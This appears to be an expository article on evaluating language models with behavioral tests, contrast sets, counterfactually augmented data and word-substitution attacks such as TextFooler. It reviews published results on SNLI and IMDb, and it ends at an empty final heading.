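# Behavioral tests, contrast sets and counterfactual data for evaluating language models

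## Held-out accuracy, spurious cues and adversarial attacks on text

Behavioral tests, contrast sets and counterfactually augmented data evaluate language models on inputs that people write or edit for that purpose. A behavioral test checks one ability with simple constructed cases. A contrast set surrounds a test example with close variants, most of which have a different correct answer. Counterfactually augmented data pairs an original example with a version that someone rewrote to make another answer correct. Researchers developed these methods mainly between 2019 and 2022, because ordinary test scores had proved a poor guide to what models had learned.

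Spurious cues are features that predict the answer in a dataset without making the answer correct. If most reviews of horror films in a dataset are negative, a classifier can do well by treating the word "horror" as a sign of a negative review. In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) point out that standard statistical learning has no term for this problem, because the word does predict the label. They borrow a definition from causal reasoning, in which a cue is spurious if changing it would not change the correct label. For example, a positive review would still be positive if "horror" were replaced with "comedy".

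### Training data, test data and gold labels

To build a classifier, developers collect inputs and have annotators label each one with the answer they consider correct, called the gold label. The developers train the model on part of this collection, the training set, and test it on the rest, the test set. The share of test examples that the model answers correctly is its held-out accuracy. Testing on held-out examples helps detect a model that has merely memorized its training data, but it doesn't detect a flaw that runs through the whole collection, because the test set has the same flaw.

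Three tasks recur in the experiments on this subject:

- **Sentiment analysis** means deciding whether a text is positive or negative. The IMDb dataset contains 50,000 film reviews, half for training and half for testing; SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, has single sentences and phrases from film reviews. "Perfect performance by the actor" is positive.
- **Natural language inference (NLI)** means deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails a second, the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (the "neutral" label). The premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport". The best-known dataset is SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus.
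- **Duplicate-question detection** means deciding whether two questions ask for the same thing. The usual dataset is QQP, pairs of questions from the website Quora. "How do I learn to swim?" and "What is the best way to learn swimming?" would count as duplicates, and "How do I teach my son to swim?" would not match either.

SNLI shows that a careful held-out split can still fail to expose the flaw. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave about 2,500 crowd workers photo captions without the photos. For each caption, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the scene (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). This produced about 570,000 pairs, of which 10,000 went into the test set. Four more workers judged each test pair, and the gold label was the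 answer chosen by at least three of the five people, including the writer. For the premise "An older and younger man smiling" and a hypothesis about two men laughing at cats, four people chose neutral and one chose entailment, so the gold label is neutral. Only about 2% of the pairs checked this way had no majority.

Bowman and colleagues also kept each caption within a single part of the split, so no test premise appears in training. But the same crowd wrote the hypotheses for both the training and test sets, from the same instructions and the same sort of caption. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) calls the result a systematic gap. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in an SNLI entailment pair, in training or in test, though they often occur in contradictions. If a model learns the rule "sleeping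 means contradiction" from the training set, the rule will also work on the test set, so held-out accuracy can't be used to distinguish that model from one that compares the two sentences.

### What a classifier can do without the premise

In 2018 two groups measured how accurate such rules can be by training NLI classifiers on the hypothesis alone. Without the premise, a classifier should do little better than guessing. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used fastText, an off-the-shelf program that classifies a text only by the words and word pairs it contains. It labeled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with premises from fiction, letters, telephone speech and other genres, it reached 53.9% and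 52.3%, compared with a baseline of about 35%.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, got 69.0% on SNLI with a small hypothesis-only neural network and ran the same check on ten datasets. The model clearly beat the most-common-label baseline on six of them and equaled it on the other four. The gains were largest where people had written the hypotheses, as in SNLI. Poliak and colleagues attributed the gain on one dataset to knowledge about the world rather than a quirk of the data. Its hypotheses state, for example, that a participant in some event was sentient, and the model often guessed right because experts are sentient and campaigns are not. It still made these guesses without using the premise.

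Gururangan and colleagues traced the SNLI result mostly to annotation artifacts, spurious cues that arise from the way annotators write or select the data. Workers had to write three sentences per caption quickly, so they relied on recipes. For an entailment, they made the caption vaguer, replacing "dog" with "animal", "guitar" with "instrument", or an exact number with "some" or "at least". For a neutral sentence, they added a detail that the caption did not settle, often a purpose or a cause, so "because" and adjectives like "tall" and "sad" became cues for neutral. For a contradiction, they negated something or described the people in the picture as asleep, since sleeping rules out nearly any other activity. "Cat" is probably a cue for contradiction because many of the photos show dogs.

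The instructions may have caused some of this. Their worked example paired the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" with a true sentence ("There are animals outdoors"), a possible one (puppies running "to catch a stick") and a false one (pets on a couch). In the data, "animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most typical of entailment, and purpose clauses are typical of neutral. Gururangan and colleagues say the example likely primed the annotators, but nobody reran the collection with a different example to check.

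Sentence length also helps predict the label. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more tokens (roughly, words) are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments.

Poliak and colleagues measure how much a single word reveals about the label by dividing the number of hypotheses with word *w* and label *l* by the number of hypotheses with *w*. "Nobody" occurs 52 times in their SNLI list, always in a contradiction, so it scores 1.00. "Sleeping" scores 0.88 over 108 occurrences. Words this revealing are rare, though. None of the five words that Gururangan and colleagues found most typical of SNLI contradictions appears in more than 3.2% of them, so the 67% must come from many small cues combined.

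To test whether full NLI models, which also see the premise, rely on the same cues, Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into an Easy part, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and a Hard part, which it got wrong. The best of three strong models of the time scored 93.4% on Easy and 72.7% on Hard, for 86.5% overall. They conclude from this drop that the models rely heavily on artifacts. Still, the model must have used the premise a good deal to score 72.7% on pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier always gets wrong. The Hard part also has a new artifact, because removing the contradictions that contain "no" leaves the word mostly in pairs with the other two labels.

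Later work suggests that text written by language models has the same problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) tested model-written hypotheses using BERT, a 2018 Google language model that researchers adapt to a task by further training. A hypothesis-only version trained only on human-written SNLI pairs scored 72% on human-written pairs and 88% on pairs from GPT-4. GPT-4's hypotheses apparently contain some of the same cues as the crowd workers', in stronger form. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the strongest signs of contradiction in SNLI.

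### How a word-substitution attack works

Security-minded researchers look for model weaknesses with adversarial attacks, which start from an input the model gets right and search for a small change that makes it go wrong. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) breaks attacks on text into four parts: a goal (usually any wrong label), constraints on the permitted edits, a way to generate candidate edits, and a way to search through them. In its example, the one-line review above, BERT rates "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, but rates it negative with 100% confidence when "Spotless" replaces "Perfect".

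That edit came from TextFooler, the attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced. TextFooler needs no access to the inside of the model, only its labels and confidence scores, and it proceeds as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. (If the deletion by itself flips the label, add the rise in confidence in the new one.) Rank the words by this score and drop function words such as "the" and "when".
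2. For the top-ranked word, collect up to 50 near-synonyms, using word vectors built to place synonyms close together, and keep those with the same part of speech.
3. Put each candidate into the sentence and discard it if a second program, which scores the similarity of whole sentences, puts the new version below a set threshold.
4. Query the model with what is left. If any candidate flips the prediction, choose the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stop.
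5. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most and go on to the next word. If the words run out, the attack has failed.

On 1,000 IMDb reviews, the procedure cut BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words, using about 1,100 queries per review. On a set of single-sentence film reviews, it cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, but only to 68.3% when Jin and colleagues chose which words to replace at random instead of by ranking.

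Attack success rate sums up such results:

attack success rate = (initially correct inputs that the attack turns wrong) ÷ (initially correct inputs)

Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly. The attack skips the 10 that are already wrong, tries the other 90 and finds a permitted edit that makes the model mislabel 72 of them. The success rate is 72/90, or 80%, and accuracy after the attack is 18/100, or 18%. *TextDecepter* (2020) instead defines the success rate as accuracy before the attack minus accuracy after it, which here would be 72 points. For BERT on IMDb, the first definition gives 85% and the second gives 77 points, so success rates from different papers are not directly comparable unless the papers use the same definition.

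Interpreting an attack's success rate also requires checking its constraints, because looser limits on permitted changes raise the rate. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning of the passage. The average answer was 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 means "agree". In one example, TextFooler changed the description of a film from "riveting" and a "surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling" and a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". When the researchers tightened the similarity thresholds to match human judgment and added a grammar checker, the success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

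Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks by four methods fail to preserve meaning. The estimate rests on judgments of single words. Raters at least somewhat agreed that 24% of TextFooler's substitutions, seen in context, kept the meaning. If an attack needs two substitutions, the chance that both keep the meaning is 0.24 × 0.24, or about 6%, and it falls with every further substitution. This standard is severe, since one poor synonym disqualifies a whole review that may still be plainly negative. Jin and colleagues had asked people to label the altered texts, and the labels matched those of the originals for 92% of film-review sentences and 85% of SNLI pairs. The two findings are compatible because a substitution can change a text's meaning without changing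 its sentiment. However, in the human evaluation in *Elephant in the Room* (2020), some of the attacks' success came from flipping the sentiment itself, in which case the model is right to change its answer.

### Two kinds of edit and two kinds of error

What matters for scoring a model is therefore whether the gold label survives the edit. A label-preserving edit leaves it as it was, and a label-changing edit makes a different gold label correct. Each gives the model its own way to fail, as the one-line review shows (the "dreadful" version is an illustration, not a reported test):

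| Edit to "Perfect performance by the actor" | Gold label after the edit | Model still predicts positive | Model now predicts negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Perfect" becomes "Spotless" (label-preserving) | Positive | Correct | Excessive sensitivity |
| "Perfect" becomes "Dreadful" (label-changing) | Negative | Excessive invariance | Correct |

A model is excessively sensitive if its prediction changes when an edit to the input leaves the gold label unchanged. It is excessively invariant if its prediction stays the same when the edit changes the gold label. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) calls inputs that expose the first error "fickle" and inputs that expose the second "obstinate". Word-substitution attacks search only for fickle inputs, so a model that labeled every review positive would have an attack success rate of zero.

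Whether an edit changes the right answer depends on the task as well as on the words. Morris and colleagues note that changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps a sentence's meaning but changes the right answer if the task is to tell modern from early modern English. In an NLI example from Jin and colleagues, the premise "a kid with red hat is running" entails "a kid is running", but replacing "kid" with "girl" in the hypothesis makes the pair neutral, because the kid may be a boy. The same swap would rarely change the label of a film review. Scoring the attack against the original NLI label would count a model's correct switch to neutral as a successful attack.

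Label-changing edits are older than attacks. Linguists have long used minimal pairs, two expressions that differ in a single element, so any difference in meaning or acceptability must come from that element. For example, "pin" and "bin" show that English distinguishes *p* from *b*. The Winograd schemas apply the idea to pronouns. Hector Levesque proposed them in 2011 as a test of machine understanding, and Gardner and colleagues cite them as a forerunner of contrast sets. In "People raise dogs because they are obedient", "they" means the dogs, but if the ending is "afraid of thieves", "they" means the people. The two versions share nearly every word, so word counts do little to identify what "they" refers to.

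One of the ten datasets that Poliak and colleagues examined recasts sentences like these as NLI pairs. On that dataset, the hypothesis-only model scored 49.95%, no better than always giving the same answer. The best published system that also read the premise scored 49.5%.

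## Reviews and sentence pairs rewritten to flip the label

Winograd schemas are hard to write and cover only pronouns. To create similar pairs from ordinary film reviews and SNLI examples, Kaushik and colleagues (ICLR 2020) paid crowd workers to rewrite thousands of existing texts. The resulting pairs are called counterfactually augmented data (CAD).

The method follows from the paper's causal definition of spuriousness. An association is spurious if it results from confounding, for instance when two things have a common cause, and not if one causes the other, directly or through intermediate steps. For example, a small budget might push a producer toward both horror and a weak script. The word "horror" would then be associated with bad reviews, although neither causes the other. The definition suggests a test by intervention, in which one feature is changed to see whether the label still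 applies. No program could change the sentiment of a text and leave everything else alone, so Kaushik and colleagues had people do it. They used the idea of intervention from causal theory but not its mathematics.

### What the editors did

The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each saw a text and a new label and had to make a small number of changes under three conditions:

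1. The new label accurately describes the revised text.
2. The revised text is coherent.
3. The worker changes nothing unnecessarily.

The third condition separates the features of a text that determine its label from those that only correlate with it. A negative review of a horror film can become positive without losing the word "horror", so the editor should leave it in.

Kaushik and colleagues accepted only workers who lived in the US, had completed at least 500 tasks and had an approval rate above 97%. They left out the longest 20% of IMDb reviews, drew 2,500 of the rest, half positive and half negative, and gave each to two workers to revise. Over four weeks they read every revision themselves and rejected about 2%, mostly because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam. For 60 reviews, neither revision passed. They paired each of the remaining 2,440 originals with one revision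 picked at random, and used 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for tuning and 488 for testing.

The authors found eight common types of edit, some of them quite indirect:

- **Recasting a fact as a hope.** The world of Atlantis "is fantastic" in the original and "is supposed to be fantastic" in the revision.
- **Suggesting sarcasm.** One editor put quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic" and added "(who are they kidding?)".
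- **Changing a rating.** "One of the worst ever scenes", with 3 stars out of 10, became "one of the wildest ever scenes", with 8.

Two people editing the same review to flip its label often changed different words. Kaushik and colleagues measured the overlap by dividing the number of positions both editors had changed by the number at least one had changed. The average was 25.5%, with 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 words and 16.2% for the longest ones. Evidently there are many ways to reverse a long review's verdict, so the words changed in any one revision are enough to flip the label but need not include every word that expresses the sentiment.

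For NLI, workers rewrote the hypothesis of an SNLI pair twice, once for each of the two labels the pair did not have, and left the premise unchanged. In a separate task, workers rewrote the premise in the same way and left the hypothesis unchanged. For example, the premise "An elderly woman in a crowd pushing a wheelchair" entails the hypothesis "There is an elderly woman in a crowd". A worker changed "woman" to "person" in the premise, which made the pair neutral.

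Three other workers judged each rewritten pair, and the researchers settled any disagreements. They kept an original only if all four of its rewrites were valid, which removed about 9% of the data. This left 1,666 originals with 6,664 rewrites for training and 400 originals with 1,600 rewrites for testing.

Workers earned 65 cents for each revision and 15 cents for each verification, and the whole collection cost $10,778.14. Revising a review took about five minutes, so revision paid roughly $7.80 an hour.

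### Sentiment classifiers on the revised reviews

Kaushik and colleagues trained several kinds of classifier on the originals, the revisions or both. The three below show the range. The support vector machine (SVM) is a linear model that gives each word a weight and adds up the weights, ignoring word order. The Bi-LSTM is a small neural network that processes the words in order, forwards and backwards, and is trained only on the training reviews. BERT had already been trained on a large amount of other text. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on the 488 original test reviews, then on their 488 revisions.

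| Training reviews | SVM | Bi-LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0 / 51.0 | 79.3 / 55.7 | 87.4 / 82.2 |
| 1,707 revisions | 58.3 / 91.2 | 62.5 / 89.1 | 80.4 / 90.8 |
| Both (3,414) | 83.7 / 87.3 | 81.5 / 92.0 | 88.5 / 95.1 |
| 3,414 originals | 85.1 / 54.3 | 80.4 / 59.6 | 90.2 / 86.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8 / 60.9 | 86.3 / 68.0 | 93.2 / 88.3 |

The SVM's fall from 80.0% to 51.0% follows largely from how it works. Its score for a revised review is roughly its score for the original, minus the weights of the words the editor removed, plus the weights of the words the editor added. Suppose a review scores +3.0 and the editor replaces words worth +1.0 with words worth −1.0. The new score is +1.0, so the SVM still classifies the review as positive. To change that, the edited words would have to outweigh all the words left in place, and editors were instructed to leave nearly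 all of the review unchanged.

The SVM scored 80.0% on the original reviews, so it was not simply guessing, even though its 51.0% on the revisions is close to chance (half of them are positive). A model that never reacted to the edits would score 20.0% on the revisions, because it would be right only where it had been wrong on the original. The SVM must have labeled both versions correctly in between 31% (80.0 + 51.0 − 100) and 51% of the pairs, so it did react to the edits, but not often enough.

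Some of the words that kept the score from changing are relevant to sentiment. "Fantastic" is a real sign of praise, and it remains in "supposed to be fantastic". A word-counting model with no weight on "horror" would also get that sentence wrong, because it can't combine "supposed" with "fantastic". The SVM's drop in accuracy therefore reflects both reliance on irrelevant words and an inability to handle context, and the accuracy figures don't separate the two.

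BERT has less of both problems. It computes its representation of each word from the surrounding words, so "fantastic" can count differently after "supposed to be". Kaushik and colleagues suggest that its pretraining may also help, since patterns peculiar to IMDb may not have held in the larger body of text used for pretraining. The result for ELMo, a neural model that also starts from pretrained word representations, fits this explanation. Its accuracy fell from 81.9% to 66.7%, a smaller drop than the Bi-LSTM's and a larger one than BERT's.

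### How "horror" and "romantic" lose their weight

Kaushik and colleagues also inspected the weights of the linear model. When they trained it on the originals, "romantic", "will", "my", "has" and "lives" were strong predictors of a positive review, and "horror", "jesus", "minutes", "your" and "script" of a negative one. When they trained it on originals and revisions together, these words were no longer predictive.

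Suppose 100 original reviews contain "horror", 70 of them negative and 30 positive. The editors reverse the verdict of each but leave the word in, so 70 of the revisions are positive and 30 are negative. The combined set then has 100 positive and 100 negative reviews with "horror", and the word no longer gives any information about the label. The same happens to "romantic", which appears mostly in positive reviews in the original set. "Excellent" and "awful" still predict the label, because editors remove them when they reverse the verdict.

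The same count helps explain the second row of the table. In the revisions alone, "horror" signals a *positive* review, 70 to 30. An SVM trained only on revisions learns the background words with their signs reversed, which helps account for its 58.3% accuracy on originals. The cancellation also requires roughly equal numbers of originals and revisions. Adding the 1,707 revisions to 19,000 originals raised the SVM's accuracy on revised reviews from 60.9% to only 76.2%, and that of Naïve Bayes, another word-counting method, from 42.8% to 48.4%.

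The paper's claim that people never edit these words, because they have nothing to do with sentiment, is slightly too strong. "Even" is on the list of irrelevant negative words, but it is also among the ten words that editors most often removed when they turned a negative review positive. "Not even funny" is more negative than "not funny", so a model may have some reason to give "even" a weight.

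Why a model should use "horror" at all, when the review also contains its real verdict, is the subject of a follow-up by Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. They study a toy model with two numerical features. A hidden common cause *z* affects both *x*₁, which stands for the sentiment expressed, and *x*₂, which stands for something like genre. Only *x*₁ affects the label:

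y = a·x₁ + noise

If *x*₁ is measured exactly, a linear regression gives it the weight *a* and gives *x*₂ a weight of zero. If *x*₁ is measured with noise, *x*₂ gets some weight too, because genre helps predict the sentiment that the measurement misses. The more noise there is, the more weight moves from sentiment to genre. A classifier trained on a few thousand reviews recognizes sentiment imperfectly, which should have a similar effect. Revising the reviews removes the correlation between genre and label, because each review now appears with both verdicts and the same genre. The regression then gives *x*₂ no weight, even if the measurement of *x*₁ is still noisy. The authors call their analysis speculative and concede that real text doesn't divide neatly into two such features.

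They also interpret the editor's task in two ways. In the first, the text causes the label, because an annotator reads the text and decides, and the editor changes the part that matters for that decision. In the second, the reviewer's opinion causes the text, and the editor has to write the review that the same person would have written with the opposite opinion. The second task is much harder, because someone who disliked the film might have chosen other scenes to discuss, and an editor who changes as little as possible can't reproduce that.

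### Why guessing from the hypothesis fails

The revised premises give an unusually clean test of the hypothesis-only classifiers from the 2018 studies. Take a hypothesis that was an entailment in SNLI. The editors supplied one premise that makes it neutral and one that makes it a contradiction. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis must give the same answer in all three cases. If it answers "entailment", it is right about the original and wrong about both rewrites. If it gives either of the other answers, it is wrong about the original and right about exactly one rewrite. Therefore:

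accuracy on revised premises = (100% − accuracy on originals) ÷ 2

A hypothesis-only Bi-LSTM trained on all of SNLI scored 69.0% on the original pairs. The formula gives 15.5% for the same model on the revised premises, and Kaushik and colleagues measured 15.4%. The drop therefore follows from the design of the test, and it is larger for models that guess better from hypotheses. Any hypothesis-only classifier scores exactly one third over an original and its two revised premises together.

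Revised hypotheses offer no such guarantee, because the editors wrote new sentences and could leave new cues in them, as they seem to have done. The same hypothesis-only model scored 53.2% on the revised hypotheses, compared with 34.6% for always choosing the most common label. It was not trained on these workers' sentences, so the cues it learned from SNLI must also appear in the revisions. For example, "no" is among the words that editors most often inserted when they turned an entailment or a neutral hypothesis into a contradiction.

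This probably explains part of the difference between the two tests for BERT, which is given both sentences. Trained on 500,000 SNLI pairs, BERT scored 90.4% on original pairs, 74.3% on revised hypotheses and 54.3% on revised premises. The last score is poor, but BERT evidently used the premise often, because by the formula above, a model that got 90.4% on the original pairs without using the premise would have scored under 5% on the revised premises.

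In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested more directly whether NLI models ignore the premise. They selected SNLI test pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a word-counting model had labeled correctly, since these should have the strongest artifacts. One of them edited 300 premises to change the label, and the other checked the results without seeing the intended labels. RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT, labeled about 73% of the edited pairs correctly after training only on ordinary SNLI data. A word-counting model that saw both sentences labeled 16% correctly. RoBERTa was weakest on pairs edited from neutral to entailment, where it scored 42%. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high hypothesis-only score is a warning that full models might ignore the premise, not proof that they do.

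RoBERTa's 73% is not directly comparable with BERT's 54.3%, because RoBERTa is the stronger model and some of the edits were large. One edit changed a girl walking an ox in a green field to a girl riding an ox through the Sahara.

Another check takes less work because it needs no editors. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced the premise with one from a random other pair. The right answer is then almost always neutral, so they counted how often a model changed its earlier prediction of entailment or contradiction. They ran versions of this test on ten datasets from four tasks and found that reliance on one part of the input depended mainly on the dataset. GPT-3, which learned the task from examples in its prompt, became less attentive as the number of examples grew, even as its test accuracy improved.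 A random premise is a crude edit, though, because a model that detects a change of subject from oxen to museums can still miss the difference between "woman" and "person".

Some of BERT's trouble with revised premises may also come from the pairs themselves. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on 3,332 pairs with revised premises, it scored 66.3% on test pairs of the same kind. Trained on half as many original pairs, it scored 72.2% on original test pairs. Apparently, the revised premises are harder to learn from, or their labels are less reliable. In one of the paper's examples, a woman is "reading something about scissors", the hypothesis is "A woman uses a tool", and the gold label is contradiction. Neutral seems at least as defensible, since the premise does not rule out that she is using a tool.

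### Style and editing habits as rival explanations

The drops on revised reviews may occur because these reviews are a different kind of text, and classifiers do worse on unfamiliar text. This explanation doesn't assume that the classifiers rely on spurious cues.

In one of several controls, Kaushik and colleagues tested whether the better scores after combined training came from having more data. They trained on 3,414 original reviews, as many as in the combined set. The SVM then scored 54.3% on revised reviews, compared with 87.3% after training on both originals and revisions. The revisions therefore helped in a way that more originals did not. This could be either because they canceled cues or because the SVM learned how editors write.

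Another control tested whether the unedited words alone predict sentiment. Models were trained on the original reviews with the edited words deleted, then tested on complete originals. An editor had kept the remaining text when reversing the label, so it is compatible with either label and a model should learn nothing useful from it. The SVM scored 57.8%, the Bi-LSTM 60.2% and BERT 49.2%, against 50% for guessing. This is the most direct evidence in the paper that background words predict sentiment, but the effect is small and may not be entirely spurious. Two editors of the same review overlapped little in what they changed, so some of the words that one editor left alone probably do express an opinion.

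Revised reviews have a style that classifiers can recognize. BERT distinguished them from originals with 77.3% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. A model trained on both might therefore learn to recognize which kind it has and apply separate rules to each, instead of dropping the spurious cues. This is less of a worry for NLI, where BERT's accuracy at telling revised from original sentence pairs was within about three points of always giving the most common answer.

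Schmaltz (2019), in *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels*, examined what that style consists of. His classifier, a small network on top of a larger version of BERT, correctly identified whether a review was original or revised 79.6% of the time, and did better on negative reviews (84.0%) than on positive ones (75.2%). The strongest signs of a revision included the words "terrible", "least", "bad", "worst", "poor" and "awful". Originals were more likely to contain "but", "waste" and "just". Some revisions are barely idiomatic, such as "Highly, hugely not recommended!" and "One of the bad classic comedies". Schmaltz found similar oddities in reviews edited by researchers, so careless crowd workers are not the whole cause. Reversing a verdict with the fewest possible changes tends to produce unnatural sentences.

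This style probably explains little of the SVM's collapse. A word-counting sentiment model handles blunt words like "terrible" and "awful" best, so a shift toward them should make revised reviews easier for the SVM. When trained on revisions, the SVM did score 91.2% on revisions, well above the 80.0% it scored on originals after training on originals. BERT, trained only on originals, still labeled 82.2% of the revisions correctly, so the style doesn't make them unintelligible to such a model. In the SVM trained on originals, a few blunt words could not outweigh all the words retained from the original review. BERT's accuracy dropped only about five points, and odd phrasing could plausibly account for a good part of that.

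Schmaltz suggests that much of the improvement from combined training comes from the distinctive language of the revisions. He built a training set with the same 1,707 revisions but replaced their originals with unrelated ones, so that no review appeared in both versions. On revised test reviews, his classifier scored 88.7% after training on originals alone, 96.5% with matched pairs and 95.7% with unmatched ones, so nearly all of the gain remained without pairing. However, the control does not fully isolate language, because "horror" still leans negative in the unmatched originals and positive in the revisions, and the two tendencies still roughly cancel. With 19,000 originals, 1,707 revisions are too few to cancel much, and pairing made a bigger difference. The classifier scored 94.3% with matched pairs, 90.2% with unmatched reviews and 87.9% with originals alone.

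For NLI, the editors' habits matter more than their style, because their revisions strengthened two known spurious cues, negation and word overlap. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, sorted the training edits with linguistic rules. The most common type, replacing a short phrase, had 2,760 examples, while only 200 edits changed a negation. Yet among hypotheses containing "no", "not" or "n't", the share of contradictions was higher in the revised data than in the original SNLI pairs. The share of entailments was also higher among pairs whose premise contains over 90% of the hypothesis's words. A model that treats "no" as a sign of contradiction therefore gets some of the revised hypotheses right for the wrong reason, and BERT's 74.3% on them may overstate how well it compares the two sentences.

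## Does training on rewritten examples make models more robust?

High scores on revised reviews don't prove that a model is more robust, because a model trained on revisions may only have learned the editors' writing style. A better test uses unedited text from a different source than the training data, known as out-of-domain text. Kaushik and colleagues ran their film-review classifiers, without further training, on tweets, Yelp reviews and Amazon reviews of products such as appliances, software and gift cards. In appliance reviews, for example, "excellent" should still signal praise, but the link between "horror" and a bad verdict should no longer hold.

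Each cell below gives two accuracy percentages, the first for a model trained on 3,414 original film reviews and the second for one trained on 3,414 reviews from CAD (1,707 originals and their revisions).

| Classifier | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 74.7 / 77.1 | 61.2 / 66.5 | 81.8 / 87.6 |
| Naïve Bayes | 66.9 / 82.6 | 64.6 / 73.9 | 77.5 / 89.6 |
| Bi-LSTM | 65.9 / 82.7 | 55.3 / 68.7 | 78.0 / 86.2 |
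| ELMo | 79.1 / 78.4 | 69.5 / 70.0 | 82.0 / 87.2 |
| BERT | 80.0 / 85.1 | 79.3 / 82.9 | 85.3 / 89.4 |

Models trained on CAD did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The exception was ELMo on Amazon, and ELMo's half-point gain on Twitter is too small to be much evidence of improvement.

These test sets had unequal numbers of positive and negative texts, which can help or hurt a classifier that leans toward one label. In their follow-up, Kaushik and colleagues balanced the labels and tested again, leaving out ELMo. CAD did better in all twelve comparisons, but some of the gains were much smaller than before. Naïve Bayes's gain on Amazon fell from 15.7 points to 4.3. BERT's gain fell to 3.3 points on Amazon and 2.3 on Yelp, but rose to 10.2 on Twitter. CAD also did better than originals combined with reviews whose sentiment a program had flipped.

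The first paper did not test NLI models on out-of-domain data. BERT trained on 8,300 pairs of CAD labeled 64.6% of the revised premises correctly, compared with 44.6% after training on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. On the ordinary SNLI test set, its accuracy was 73.5% with CAD and 77.8% with ordinary pairs. Training on CAD instead of ordinary pairs also reduced the accuracy of a classifier given only the hypothesis from 60.2% to 44.0% on the ordinary test set, so the rewrites removed much of the information such a classifier uses. But the revised test pairs came from the same editing process as the revised training pairs, so the 20-point gain is weak evidence about performance on unfamiliar text.

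### The linear model in numbers

The follow-up's toy model, in which a hidden cause *z* affects both sentiment (*x*₁) and genre (*x*₂) but only sentiment affects the label *y*, is simple enough to solve by hand. Set every coefficient to 1 and give every independent source of variation a variance of 1:

x₁ = z + u₁, x₂ = z + u₂, y = x₁ + u₃

Then *x*₁ and *x*₂ each have variance 2 and their covariance is 1, because they share only *z*. The label has covariance 2 with *x*₁ and 1 with *x*₂. Now suppose the classifier sees *x*₁ only through a measurement with extra noise of variance *s*. The measured variance of *x*₁ rises to 2 + *s*, and the other quantities stay the same. Linear regression chooses the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ that solve

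(2 + s)·w₁ + w₂ = 2
w₁ + 2·w₂ = 1

which gives

w₁ = 3/(3 + 2s), w₂ = s/(3 + 2s)

Suppose someone intervenes on *x*₁, setting it without regard to *z*, as an editor does by reversing a verdict and leaving the genre alone. Then *x*₁ and *x*₂ no longer have a common cause, so their covariance drops to zero, as does the covariance between *x*₂ and the label. If *x*₁ keeps its variance of 2, the equations become (2 + *s*)·*w*₁ = 2 and 2·*w*₂ = 0.

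| Noise variance *s* | Ordinary data: *w*₁ | Ordinary data: *w*₂ | After intervention: *w*₁ | After intervention: *w*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

At *s* = 3, genre counts as much as sentiment in the ordinary regression. As the noise grows without limit, the weight on sentiment, *w*₁, goes to zero and the weight on genre goes to one half. The intervention doesn't improve the measurement of sentiment, so *w*₁ still shrinks as the noise grows.

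This slightly reduces accuracy on familiar data. With *s* = 1, the ordinary regression has a mean squared error of 1.60 on data like its training data, and the regression trained after the intervention has an error of 1.67. In a new domain where genre and sentiment are unrelated, the ordinary regression's error rises to 1.76, while the other's stays at 1.67. BERT's results show the same pattern. After training on CAD, it did slightly worse on original film reviews than after training on the same number of original reviews, but better on the other three sources.

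The follow-up also solves the case in which the reviewer's opinion causes the text. Genre then gets some weight even if the measurement is perfect, because the wording is only an imperfect sign of the opinion. With all coefficients and variances set to 1, the weights are 0.625 for wording and 0.125 for genre. Rewriting the review to express the opposite opinion again reduces the weight on genre to zero.

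### Replacing words with noise

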